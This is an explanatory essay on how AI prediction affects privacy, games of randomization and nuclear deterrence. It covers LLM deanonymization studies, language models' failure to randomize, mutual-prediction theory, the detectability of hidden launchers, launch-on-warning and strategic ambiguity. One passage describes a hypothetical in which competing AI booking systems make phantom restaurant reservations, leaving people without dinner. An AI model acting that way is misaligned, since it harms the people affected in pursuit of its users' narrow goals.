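Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85 percent of the time. Removing obvious identifiers with standard anonymizing software did little to prevent this, because the clues lay in things like dialect and passing remarks about a commute. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, matched whole accounts. At best, their method found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. Older methods found almost none. In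 one test they linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. They could check the answers because these users had revealed the connection themselves, and the researchers removed it from the text before the test. People who try to keep two identities separate would presumably leave fewer clues.

The same skill can help those people. In *Large Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025), Staab and colleagues had one model guess a writer's attributes and explain which phrases revealed them, then had a model rewrite those phrases. This protected writers better than commercial anonymizers did and kept the text more useful to readers.

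AI can also predict choices in the laboratory. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialized models did in nearly every experiment. But these volunteers were choosing between gambles or learning which option paid best. They had no reason to be unpredictable, unlike penalty takers and poker players, who can randomize.

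Diseases, which AI can predict from health records, are mostly outside the patient's control. In *Learning the Natural History of Human Disease with Generative Transformers*, Shmatko and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M on the records of about 400,000 people in Britain and tested it on 1.9 million in Denmark. It estimates a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Given two people of similar age and sex, one of whom later develops a particular disease, the model ranks that person as the riskier about 76 percent of the time on average, and about 70 percent of the time for predictions ten years ahead. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. This accuracy is useful to an insurer with thousands of customers, but it leaves any one customer's future quite uncertain. Patients usually want their doctor's records to be accurate, so this result too comes from people with little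 motive to hide information, although someone applying for insurance might have one.

*The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested whether language models could tell if people in recorded interviews were lying. In one set of conditions, the models recognized 86 percent of the lies but only 20 percent of the true statements, because they judged most people to be lying. With equal numbers of lies and true statements, their accuracy would be 53 percent, barely better than chance. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in that study and might do better. But a navy hiding a submarine or a company guarding its bid is a much harder target than a volunteer lying for a small prize, and may have its own AI systems to help it hide information.

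## Can two strong predictors predict each other?

Unlike the volunteers whose choices AI predicted in the laboratory, a bank guard has a reason to be unpredictable. Suppose a bank keeps $300,000 in a large vault and $100,000 in a small one, and its only guard can watch just one vault a night. Each night a thief tries one vault. If the guard is there, he leaves with nothing; otherwise he empties the vault, and the bank refills it the next day.

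If the guard watches the large vault with probability *g*, the thief expects $300,000(1 − *g*) from trying it and $100,000*g* from trying the small one. He will go wherever he expects more, so the guard limits her losses by making the two amounts equal, which happens at *g* = 3/4. Either vault then yields him $75,000 a night on average. The thief, in turn, has to try the large vault one night in four to leave the guard indifferent.

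Now suppose the guard keeps to these proportions but never watches the small vault two nights running. To spend a quarter of her nights at the small vault, she must go there after a third of her nights at the large one. A thief who has noticed this habit tries the small vault on the night after she has guarded it, when it is certain to be unguarded, and takes $100,000. On other nights he tries the large vault, which is unguarded one time in three and so also yields $100,000 on average. Although the guard's overall proportions are still optimal, the thief's average income has risen by a third.

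| How the guard chooses | Most the thief can average per night |
|---|---|
| Random draw, large vault three nights in four | $75,000 |
| Same proportions, but never the small vault twice running | $100,000 |
| Same proportions, and the thief predicts every choice | $150,000 |
| Fair coin, which nobody can predict | $150,000 |

The fair coin does badly because it leaves the large vault unguarded half the time, and the thief tries that vault every night. If the guard instead draws at random with the right odds, the thief can study her temperament and years of her movements and still expect $75,000 from either vault, because tonight's draw doesn't depend on anything in the past.

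But the draw must be truly random. Many computer programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number, and anyone who learns that number can repeat the calculation. The guard must also draw late, because the thief could read a posted rota for the week.

### How badly people and machines randomize

Like the guard, people who try to randomize in their heads tend to switch between options too often and avoid long runs of the same one, according to research reviewed in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021).

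Simple programs can exploit such patterns. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) paid 52 students to play 300 rounds each against a program that contained several small models. Each model predicted the player's next move from a different number of past moves, and the program followed whichever model had done best in the last few rounds. It beat more than 95 percent of the students. Against one of them it won 198 rounds and lost 47. The students played the three moves almost equally often, with averages of 107 for rock, 96 for paper and 97 for scissors, so the program must have profited mainly from the order of their moves.

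Wong and colleagues found that students' moves became more random when they played against a computer that searched for patterns in them. The students' sequences could not be distinguished from computer-generated ones by how far software could compress them. Telling the students that they had to be random to win did not improve their sequences further, and the improvement disappeared after the game. Compression is a fairly lenient test, since a short sequence can pass it and still contain a pattern that a stronger predictor would find.

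Language models are worse at this than people, at least without help. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49 percent and "0" otherwise, and the models answered "0" nearly every time. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six more recent models, none of them among the strongest now available, on a version of matching pennies. A player's correct mix in this game depends on the opponent's payoffs, so raising one of the player's own prizes should not change how often that player picks the action that can win it. When the prize was eight times the base amount, the models chose that action at least 95 percent of the time instead of half. In the original experiment, 96 percent of people also chose it. Some models worked out the correct mix and then picked a single action anyway.

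Foster then gave the models a random number generator. All six could now follow odds that someone else had set. But when they had to choose their own odds, an opponent who had studied their past choices could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against four of them. This was partly because some models often didn't use the generator. A firm that lets a language model plan its guards' rounds should therefore specify the odds and require a random draw. Otherwise, a thief who has studied one firm's guards may be able to rob every firm that uses the same model.

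### Private motives that look like chance

Behaviour can look random to an opponent even when nobody is randomizing, as Harsanyi showed in *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973). Suppose the guard has a slight preference between the vaults that changes from night to night, perhaps because her knee aches and the small vault has a chair, or because the small vault is draughty. Say being at the small vault is worth anything from −$1,000 to +$1,000 to her, with every amount equally likely, and only she knows tonight's figure.

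In equilibrium, she watches the small vault when the figure is above $500, which happens on a quarter of nights. The thief can't see the figure, so he faces the same three-to-one odds as before. He tries the large vault slightly more often, 25.125 percent of the time, which makes her indifferent when the figure is $500. The guard never tosses a coin, because she has a reason for her choice every night. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, if every player has small private motives of this kind, their behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium as the motives shrink. Game theorists call this *purification*, because each player follows a "pure" strategy, meaning one without randomizing.

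A thief who could infer from the guard's limp how much she wants the chair would know where she was going, and would make $150,000 a night. AI might come to surpass people at inferring small motives from such indirect clues. If the guard suspects the danger, she can use a random device to decide where to go, which brings the thief's income back down to $75,000. This costs her only the benefit of following her comfort, which is worth about $190 a night to her.

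### When each side simulates the other

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem of mutual prediction with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on the Dover train with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. He can stay on to Dover and escape to the Continent, or get off at Canterbury. Holmes should get off at Canterbury if Moriarty expects him at Dover, but stay on if Moriarty expects that, and so on. Morgenstern argued in 1935 that perfect foresight on both sides leads to an endless chain of guesses that only an arbitrary decision can break. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), he and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem with a mixed equilibrium. With the payoffs they chose, Moriarty goes to Dover 60 percent of the time and Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60 percent of the time.

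In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven considers a similar case, in which a person wants above all to do the opposite of what a predictor expects and has all the predictor's data, scientific laws and powers of calculation. She can work out the prediction herself and then do something else. Scriven concludes that nobody could predict her even in principle. His argument does not rely on chance in physics or on gaps in the predictor's knowledge.

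Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument assumes both parties can have enough time to finish their calculations. To predict what the avoider will do, the predictor has to work out her calculations, and she has to work out his. Suppose each needs one second more than the other uses. If she uses ten seconds, he needs eleven, but then she needs twelve, and so on. Either of them can have enough time, but they can't both have enough at once.

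The reply succeeds, and it makes the answer depend on how much computing power each side has. A side with much more could predict a rival that reasons by fixed rules, and the rival could not predict it in return. The weaker side can avoid being predicted by tossing a coin to choose its move.

Mutual prediction depends on timing as well as computing power. In Young and Belmonte's model, a broker sells one player a look at the other's choice. They found no straightforward way to sell looks to both players, because one of them must commit to a choice before the broker can reveal it.

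### Learning to predict a rational opponent

Two players might instead learn each other's behaviour from experience. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that this fails in some games, even if both players are perfectly rational. In their example, A and B play matching pennies every day for treats such as ice cream and crisps. A wants the coins to match, B wants them to differ, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each treat.

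Here, a player predicts well if she gets the other player's probabilities roughly right, even if she can't tell which side of the coin the other will show. Suppose A predicts from past play that B will show tails, and so shows tails. If B is a good predictor, she expects this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them is about to randomize. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only when both options are equally good to her. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, her tastes in treats must make the two options equally good at exactly that probability. When tastes can take any value within a range, the probability of this is zero, so at least one of the players is predicting badly.

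The general theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. It makes these further assumptions:

- Chance adds a small amount to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player knows only their own payoffs.
- The same game repeats forever, and the players may be short-sighted or patient.
- Each player always chooses exactly the best strategy given their forecasts.
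- They learn about each other only by watching moves.

If the added amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to an equilibrium. An outside observer may still find regularities, since the players' average behaviour can match the equilibrium even when neither can predict the other.

Superhuman inference would threaten the last assumption. The theorem would not cover a predictor that worked out B's tastes from her shopping or messages. If both players knew all the payoffs, they could calculate the equilibrium and correctly expect each other to follow it, so better inference could help rivals predict each other's odds. The requirement that players make exactly the best choice is also strict, because a player willing to give up a fraction of a cent could randomize without being perfectly indifferent.

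Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a more hopeful theorem earlier, in 1993. Players in a repeated game learn to predict each other, and come close to playing an equilibrium, if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose A and B each believe that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias. A's best reply to almost any estimate of that bias is a definite heads or tails, and so is B's. Neither is then tossing a coin, so neither had considered the strategy the other is really using. Foster and Young credit the economist John Nachbar with showing how general this difficulty is.

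*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gave the first broad set of strategies that meets the condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Both rely on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program itself consults the oracle.

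Scriven's contrarian shows how the device works. It can be written as a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print heads or tails, then prints whichever the oracle says is less likely. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random with equal odds. The program then prints heads half the time, and because neither outcome is more likely, neither answer is wrong. Players who share such an oracle can each give some probability to the other's actual strategy. In repeated matching pennies, if they care little about the future, they end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

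This does not contradict Foster and Young. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the payoffs in their model cannot vary by arbitrary amounts, and that the oracle has enough freedom to make two actions exactly equal in value. Their result shows that mutual prediction is logically consistent, but not that real rivals could achieve it. A computer can only approximate the oracle, with no way to tell how close the approximation is. All the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. This seems especially implausible for two hostile states with separate AI systems. Players who can read each other's programs have other options, which depend on commitment as much as on prediction.

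### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People react to forecasts as well as to moves. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction*. For example, suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 90 percent minus half the probability that a famous forecaster publishes, because confident supporters stay at home. If the forecaster publishes 90 percent, the true chance drops to 45. Publishing 45 raises it to 67.5, and publishing 67.5 lowers it to about 56. The revisions converge on 60 percent, the only forecast that is still accurate after people hear it.

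Public forecasts can therefore be accurate when people react to them only mildly. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by more than a point, each revision would land further from the accurate figure than the last. If supporters all stayed at home as soon as the forecast passed some threshold, there might be no accurate figure to publish, and the forecaster could be accurate only by keeping the forecast private.

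In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI systems trained on data from before they existed. As an extreme case, they imagine an AI that can predict everything except how others will respond to its deployment. In one of their scenarios, competing booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder a system exploits a pattern, the faster others abandon that pattern. The thief has this problem too, since a guard who keeps losing $100,000 a night will eventually change her routine.

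The scenarios are hypothetical, and the blind spot comes from how developers train such systems and isn't logically necessary. The election forecaster found an accurate figure by taking the reaction into account, and developers could similarly train an AI on reactions to earlier systems. But a much stronger system may provoke reactions that earlier ones didn't, and its designers would have little data on them.

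### What no predictor can remove

No predictor can improve on the odds of a truly random draw that has not happened yet. In a game like the guard's, two players cannot both be certain of each other's next move, however capable they are, because at least one of them would then want to change their own move. One player can be certain if the other reasons by fixed rules and has less time or computing power. A good enough predictor can work out habits, private motives and rotas that have already been posted.

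Randomizing also protects only what people choose. A contractor can't randomize what a job will cost, and a patient can't randomize whether they have heart disease. Even a random choice loses its protection once someone carries it out. If a navy picks a submarine's patrol area by lot, no forecaster can predict the area better than chance, but a sensor might find the submarine once it is there.

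## Would nuclear deterrence survive if hidden weapons could be found?

Much of nuclear deterrence relies on sensors failing to find submarines and other hidden weapons. Weapons that survive a nuclear attack give a country *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate. While two rivals both have it, neither can attack the other without inviting its own destruction. The number of warheads a country owns therefore matters less than the number it would have left after an attack.

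The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes how countries keep some weapons safe by putting missiles in reinforced silos, hiding them, or building too many for an attacker to destroy. Silos have lost much of their value. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 better accuracy had raised this to about 90 percent. If warheads succeed or fail independently at that rate, an attacker who aims three at each of 200 silos should expect fewer than one silo to survive. Silos are also visible in commercial satellite images. Retaliation therefore depends largely on submarines and, in Russia and China, also on truck-mounted missiles that move between hiding places.

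### How many launchers can an attacker afford to miss?

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average 100(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
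| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Each percentage in the first column is the chance that three steps all succeed. The attacker must find the launcher, the launcher must still be there when the warhead arrives, and the warhead must work. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the attacker has a 97 percent chance of destroying any given launcher but only a 5 percent chance of destroying all 100. Extra warheads make up for duds, but they don't help against a launcher the attacker never found.

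This arithmetic gives little protection to a country with few targets. If the country keeps only one missile submarine at sea, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying it has the same chance of eliminating all the nuclear weapons the country has at sea.

Mobile launchers can survive even perfect surveillance. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that it takes time to pass on a launcher's position and deliver a weapon, and the launcher may have left by then. If an attacker saw all 100 of a country's launchers but one in ten moved during that interval, the strike would still miss about ten. The attacker could bombard everywhere a launcher might have reached, but doubling the launcher's speed quadruples that area.

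The attacker's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it uses the same sensors, software and informants to find every launcher. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the defender has learned to fool the system, in which case the attacker misses an average of 30 out of 100 launchers. Otherwise, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 99.9 percent. Its average success rate is then 98.4 percent per launcher. If errors were independent, that rate would give a 20 percent chance of destroying all 100, but here the chance is 86 percent. For a given average accuracy, shared errors make complete success more likely, but they also make failure much worse, since the attacker has a 5 percent chance of facing about 30 surviving launchers. Sharper sensors would not remove that risk unless they also made the system harder to fool.

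Leaders would also have to trust the estimated rate. If they think the true rate is equally likely to be 99.9 or 95 percent, the chance that nothing survives is about 46 percent, half of what it would be if they were sure of 99.9. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was at least 99.9 percent, they would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani stress in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. A country can practise tracking launchers in peacetime, but its rival may behave quite differently in a crisis.

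The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 gives some idea of how large this doubt can be. By day 16, Israel's military reported that it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In late March, *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported that another third of the missiles were probably damaged or buried. In May, the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* relayed a Washington Post report that, according to US intelligence, Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers. The US commander called such reports "not accurate" but gave no figure of his own. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile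 Arsenal* (2026), from a think tank that favours further strikes, puts the loss at about half of the launchers.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as disabled, since a launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance is out of use only until someone digs it out. The United States and Israel were also using conventional weapons, and a nuclear attacker could more easily destroy the launchers it located. But they had nearly 40 days of bombing to look for launchers and correct their mistakes, while a nuclear attacker would have minutes or hours and would need to know the launcher count beforehand.

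### How much retaliation is enough to deter?

Many specialists think an attacker would need to be nearly certain of avoiding nuclear retaliation. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter, because even a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. This is persuasive in peacetime, since few political gains are worth even a 10 percent chance of losing several cities.

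In a crisis, however, waiting may also be dangerous. Let *r* be the chance that at least one launcher survives an attack, and *q* the chance that the rival is about to strike first. If any retaliation would be as disastrous as being struck first, attacking is less dangerous than waiting only when *q* is greater than *r*. For a state that can destroy each of 100 launchers with 99 percent probability, *r* is 63 percent, so it should wait unless it thinks a strike is more likely than that. At 99.9 percent, *r* falls to about 10 percent, and attacking could look safer even if the state thought a strike was only slightly more likely than that.

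Mutual restraint can still be an equilibrium at 99.9 percent, because a government that trusts its rival to wait can safely wait too. But better information makes peace less assured. If both sides can find each other's launchers, each knows that a small scare could provoke the other, which gives it more reason to be afraid.

This calculation treats one surviving launcher as equivalent to 100. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over that assumption. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is not a meaningful victory, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Suppose the attacker can destroy each of 100 launchers with 95 percent probability, so that about five survive. An attacker who regards any retaliation as total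 ruin should strike first only if more than 99 percent sure that the enemy is about to strike, while one who thinks five missiles do one-twentieth of the harm of 100 should strike first if the chance is above 5 percent.

The second calculation understates the harm, because the first few warheads could hit the largest cities. But it shows that AI can make a crisis more dangerous without making a perfect strike possible. Better tracking may be enough when leaders believe in damage limitation, particularly if they also expect missile defences to stop some of the surviving warheads.

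Fear of retaliation is not the only thing that prevents nuclear war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to ethical and political constraints. Those constraints would remain if hidden weapons could be found, but nobody knows how well they would hold in a severe crisis without the fear of retaliation.

### Is concealment getting harder?

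Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that hidden nuclear weapons were becoming easier to find. The US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, but since then sensors had improved and computers had become much faster at processing their data. Submarines were not inherently safe either, since the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Lieber and Press expected the strongest countries to keep their arsenals safe while weaker ones struggled, and warned that cutting arsenals would leave attackers with fewer targets to find.

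China is a good test of that warning. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* uses a model by Wu Riqiang to estimate how many Chinese weapons would survive a US nuclear strike. Even if China loads all of the hundreds of silos it is building, only two or three silo-based missiles survive in the 2035 estimate. Very few mobile launchers survive a surprise attack in peacetime. If China puts its forces on high alert first, as many as 22 launchers survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS still considers an attack dangerous and very difficult, partly because the United States would have to hold back many warheads to deter Russia. The results also depend on assumed detection rates, which a real attacker would not know for sure.

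Faster scientific progress could change these estimates. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines in service for decades. Before the last one first went to sea, the science would already be fifty years past the level expected when that submarine retired. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a submarine designed with slower progress in mind could become obsolete before its planned retirement.

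*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) focuses more on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends stopping them. If AI lets the defender build interceptors for $100,000 while the attacker still pays $1 million per missile, the defender gains the advantage. Pimpale thinks similar savings on surveillance and weapons could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s for a country with a large lead in AI. The argument depends on engineering and paperwork making up most of the cost, and on the leading country building enormous systems before its rival can respond.

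The most recent academic assessment on submarines, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026), concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. It reviewed the technologies that feature most in this debate and found only one use of AI that improves detection, and only gradually. This is strong evidence about known technologies, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI might speed up the discovery of new ones. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald) concludes that countries can easily protect their land-based mobile missiles today by making simple changes to how they operate them.

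Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could greatly narrow the search for launchers, since countries already collect more images and signals than their analysts can examine, but they doubt that this would be enough. An attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher at nearly the same moment, and the defender could prevent this by obscuring or falsifying part of what the attacker sees, often with cheap equipment such as netting and dummy vehicles. A single submarine that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads.

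The defender can use AI too. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may improve military deception more than it improves surveillance, becoming a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. For example, a defender could use AI to learn which dummies look convincing. An attacker that claims to have found every hidden weapon must also be sure it has seen through every trick, including ones the defender has never used before.

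The case that concealment will hold is currently stronger for the United States and Russia. It is weaker for countries with small or poorly hidden forces, and weaker for everyone if one country's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani call periods when rivals have yet to catch up "windows of vulnerability". During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and for a time the US Navy was unusually good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

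A future window might be harder for the threatened side to notice. Rivals can see a new fleet of satellites, but not a better program for analysing data that a country already collects. A state that secretly gained the ability to find hidden weapons would not frighten its rival into acting rashly, but the rival wouldn't know that it needed better hiding places. If the rival suspected the ability, it might react whether or not the suspicion was true, as player 2 did when she thought player 1 might have peeked at the card.

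### What a threatened country can do

Decoys are among the safest responses because they threaten no one and make an attack less likely to succeed. If 100 launchers are hidden among 300 convincing dummies, an attacker with 200 weapons to spare can hit only half of the 400 vehicles, and about 50 launchers survive. Decoys work only while the attacker cannot tell them from real launchers, so the defender has to keep improving them.

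More launchers also help. With 400 launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 99 percent success rate against each one should expect four survivors instead of one, and its chance of destroying them all falls from 37 to 2 percent. Unlike dummies, extra missiles can be used in an attack, so the rival may build more in return. Adding warheads to existing missiles does less for survival because it doesn't give the attacker more targets to hit.

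When launchers are more mobile, the attacker's information goes out of date sooner. This can restore stability if the launchers move all the time, but faster driving causes more accidents. A country that disperses its launchers only in a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack. Submarines are easier to protect close to home, but targets can then be out of range. CSIS notes that China's newest submarine-launched missile could not reach most of the United States from protected Chinese waters.

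A country whose weapons might not survive an attack can also adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing when its sensors detect incoming missiles, before any have landed. Even exposed silos may then help deter a deliberate attack. But land-based missiles take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. Leaders would have to identify the attack and decide how to respond within that time.

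False alarms are the main danger. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. Suppose that in some crisis the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000, and the warning system detects every attack but has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm when there is none. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9 percent, so a country that launched automatically would usually be responding to a false alarm.

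Better AI could reduce false alarms, and Horowitz notes that recognizing a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. But developers would have to train such a system mostly on simulated attacks, because no large collections of real ones exist. Operators under pressure might also trust it too readily.

Delegating launch authority to lower-ranking commanders has a similar drawback. It allows retaliation after an attack has killed the leadership, but it also means more people could start a war by mistake. Decoys and routine movement are better responses than early launch or delegation because they reduce the incentive to attack without requiring anyone to decide faster. Countries could also agree to limit some of these systems, although the country with the best ones may see little to gain.

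### Why insecure countries may automate

Horowitz argues that the less confident a country is in its second-strike forces, the more willing it will be to use AI in dangerous ways. A country that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes of a war has more to gain from a machine that reacts quickly, even an unreliable one, than a country whose well-hidden submarines let it wait for a human decision. Better surveillance by one side could therefore lead the other to automate, and the first side would then face a greater risk of accidental attack.

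Horowitz expects Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the long-range torpedo Poseidon, while the United States committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. The Soviet Perimeter system is a Cold War precedent. By most accounts, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff.

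These examples fit the argument but don't prove it. Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and Horowitz says autocrats have a separate reason to automate because they may not trust their soldiers to obey a launch order. We can't yet separate the two motives, and Horowitz says the link between insecure forces and automation will be tested in the coming years. Militaries also have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

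Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest soon after a technology arrives, when people tend to overestimate it. A government unsure that its nuclear forces would survive an attack might then give a warning system more authority than its accuracy justifies, while a rival that overestimates its own surveillance might take greater risks in a crisis. Secure forces would reduce the temptation to automate but might not remove it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective, which would give even a country with well-hidden weapons a reason to automate.

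## What happens when arsenals and intentions stop being ambiguous?

Russia and China are known to have nuclear missiles, even if outsiders can't locate every launcher. Some governments have tried to hide whether they had such weapons. Others hide what they would do in a war, as the United States does over Taiwan. Better inference might settle these questions, but the effect would depend on what the other side wants to do with the answers.

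### Deterrence by doubt

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) analyses a game between a big power and a small one. The small power secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. There is a small chance that the small power's government is "crazy" and might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons, but they can't tell what kind of government owns them.

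The small power doesn't know which of three kinds of leader the big power has. A dove doesn't want to attack even an unarmed country, and a hawk attacks whether or not the country is armed. An opportunist attacks an unarmed country but leaves an armed one alone, unless the opportunist thinks the armed country's government is probably crazy.

In an example with invented numbers, 40 percent of the big power's possible leaders are doves who would never attack, 50 percent are opportunists and 10 percent are hawks. The other country's weapons programme succeeds 80 percent of the time. One government in ten is crazy and always tries to arm. The big power loses 10 if it attacks an armed country. If it leaves the country armed, it loses 6 when the government is normal and 16 when the government is crazy, or 7 on average. Opportunists gain between 0 and 3 from an attack, with every amount equally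 likely. Leaders who gain more than 3 are hawks, because their gain reduces the loss from attacking an armed country to less than 7.

If inspectors reveal everything, everyone except the doves attacks an unarmed small power, so its chance of being attacked is 60 percent. Weapons lower that chance to 10 percent, because only hawks attack an armed one. Every government therefore tries to get weapons, and the small power ends up armed 80 percent of the time.

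Without inspections, the big power can't see the small power's weapons, so they help the small power fight back but don't make an attack less likely. Suppose the programme costs 40 percent of its expected value in a war. A normal government will then pay for it only if the chance of an attack is at least 40 percent. In equilibrium that chance is exactly 40 percent, normal governments try to arm seven times in twelve, and the small power is armed half the time. An opportunist who attacks therefore has an even chance of losing 10, and opportunists who would gain less than 1.2 hold back. This "deterrence by doubt" protects the small power even when it has no weapons.

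In this example, forced disclosure thus raises the chance that the small power is armed from 50 to 80 percent. Every kind of big-power leader is better off with doubt about whether the small power is armed, including the opportunists who would have liked to know. But doubt also raises the chance of an attack from 20 to 40 percent, because the keener opportunists now attack countries that turn out to be armed. The small power may prefer disclosure because it prevents these mistaken attacks.

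An armed small power could try to stop such attacks by showing its weapons. It doesn't, because the big power would take an unexpected display as a sign that the small power's government was crazy, and would attack unless it was a dove.

The usual argument for inspections is right when weapons are very expensive or very cheap. The table gives the ranges for these numbers.

| Cost of the programme, as a share of its expected value in war | What a normal government does | Who in the big power prefers doubt |
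|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | Stays unarmed if inspected | Nobody |
| About 25% to 60% | Always tries to arm if inspected, less often if not | Every kind of leader |
| 20% to about 25% | Always tries to arm if inspected, slightly less often if not | Hawks, doves and some opportunists |
| Below 20% | Always tries to arm | Nobody, and opportunists prefer inspections |

In the third row, the big power's statements can also matter. Some opportunists demand inspections, knowing that the small power will respond by trying to arm. Doves speak softly to discourage the small power from arming, and hawks do the same because they would rather attack an unarmed country. Soft words therefore reassure the small power only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

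The big power would not face this trade-off if it could credibly promise to leave a disarmed country alone, but an opportunist would break that promise. *Sanctions with Inspectors* rates the credibility of the assurances Iraq received as low in 2002 and even lower in 2003.

Iraq is also Baliga and Sjöström's main example. Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but no longer had them by the end of the decade. They cite research showing that he told his inner circle the weapons were gone but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack.

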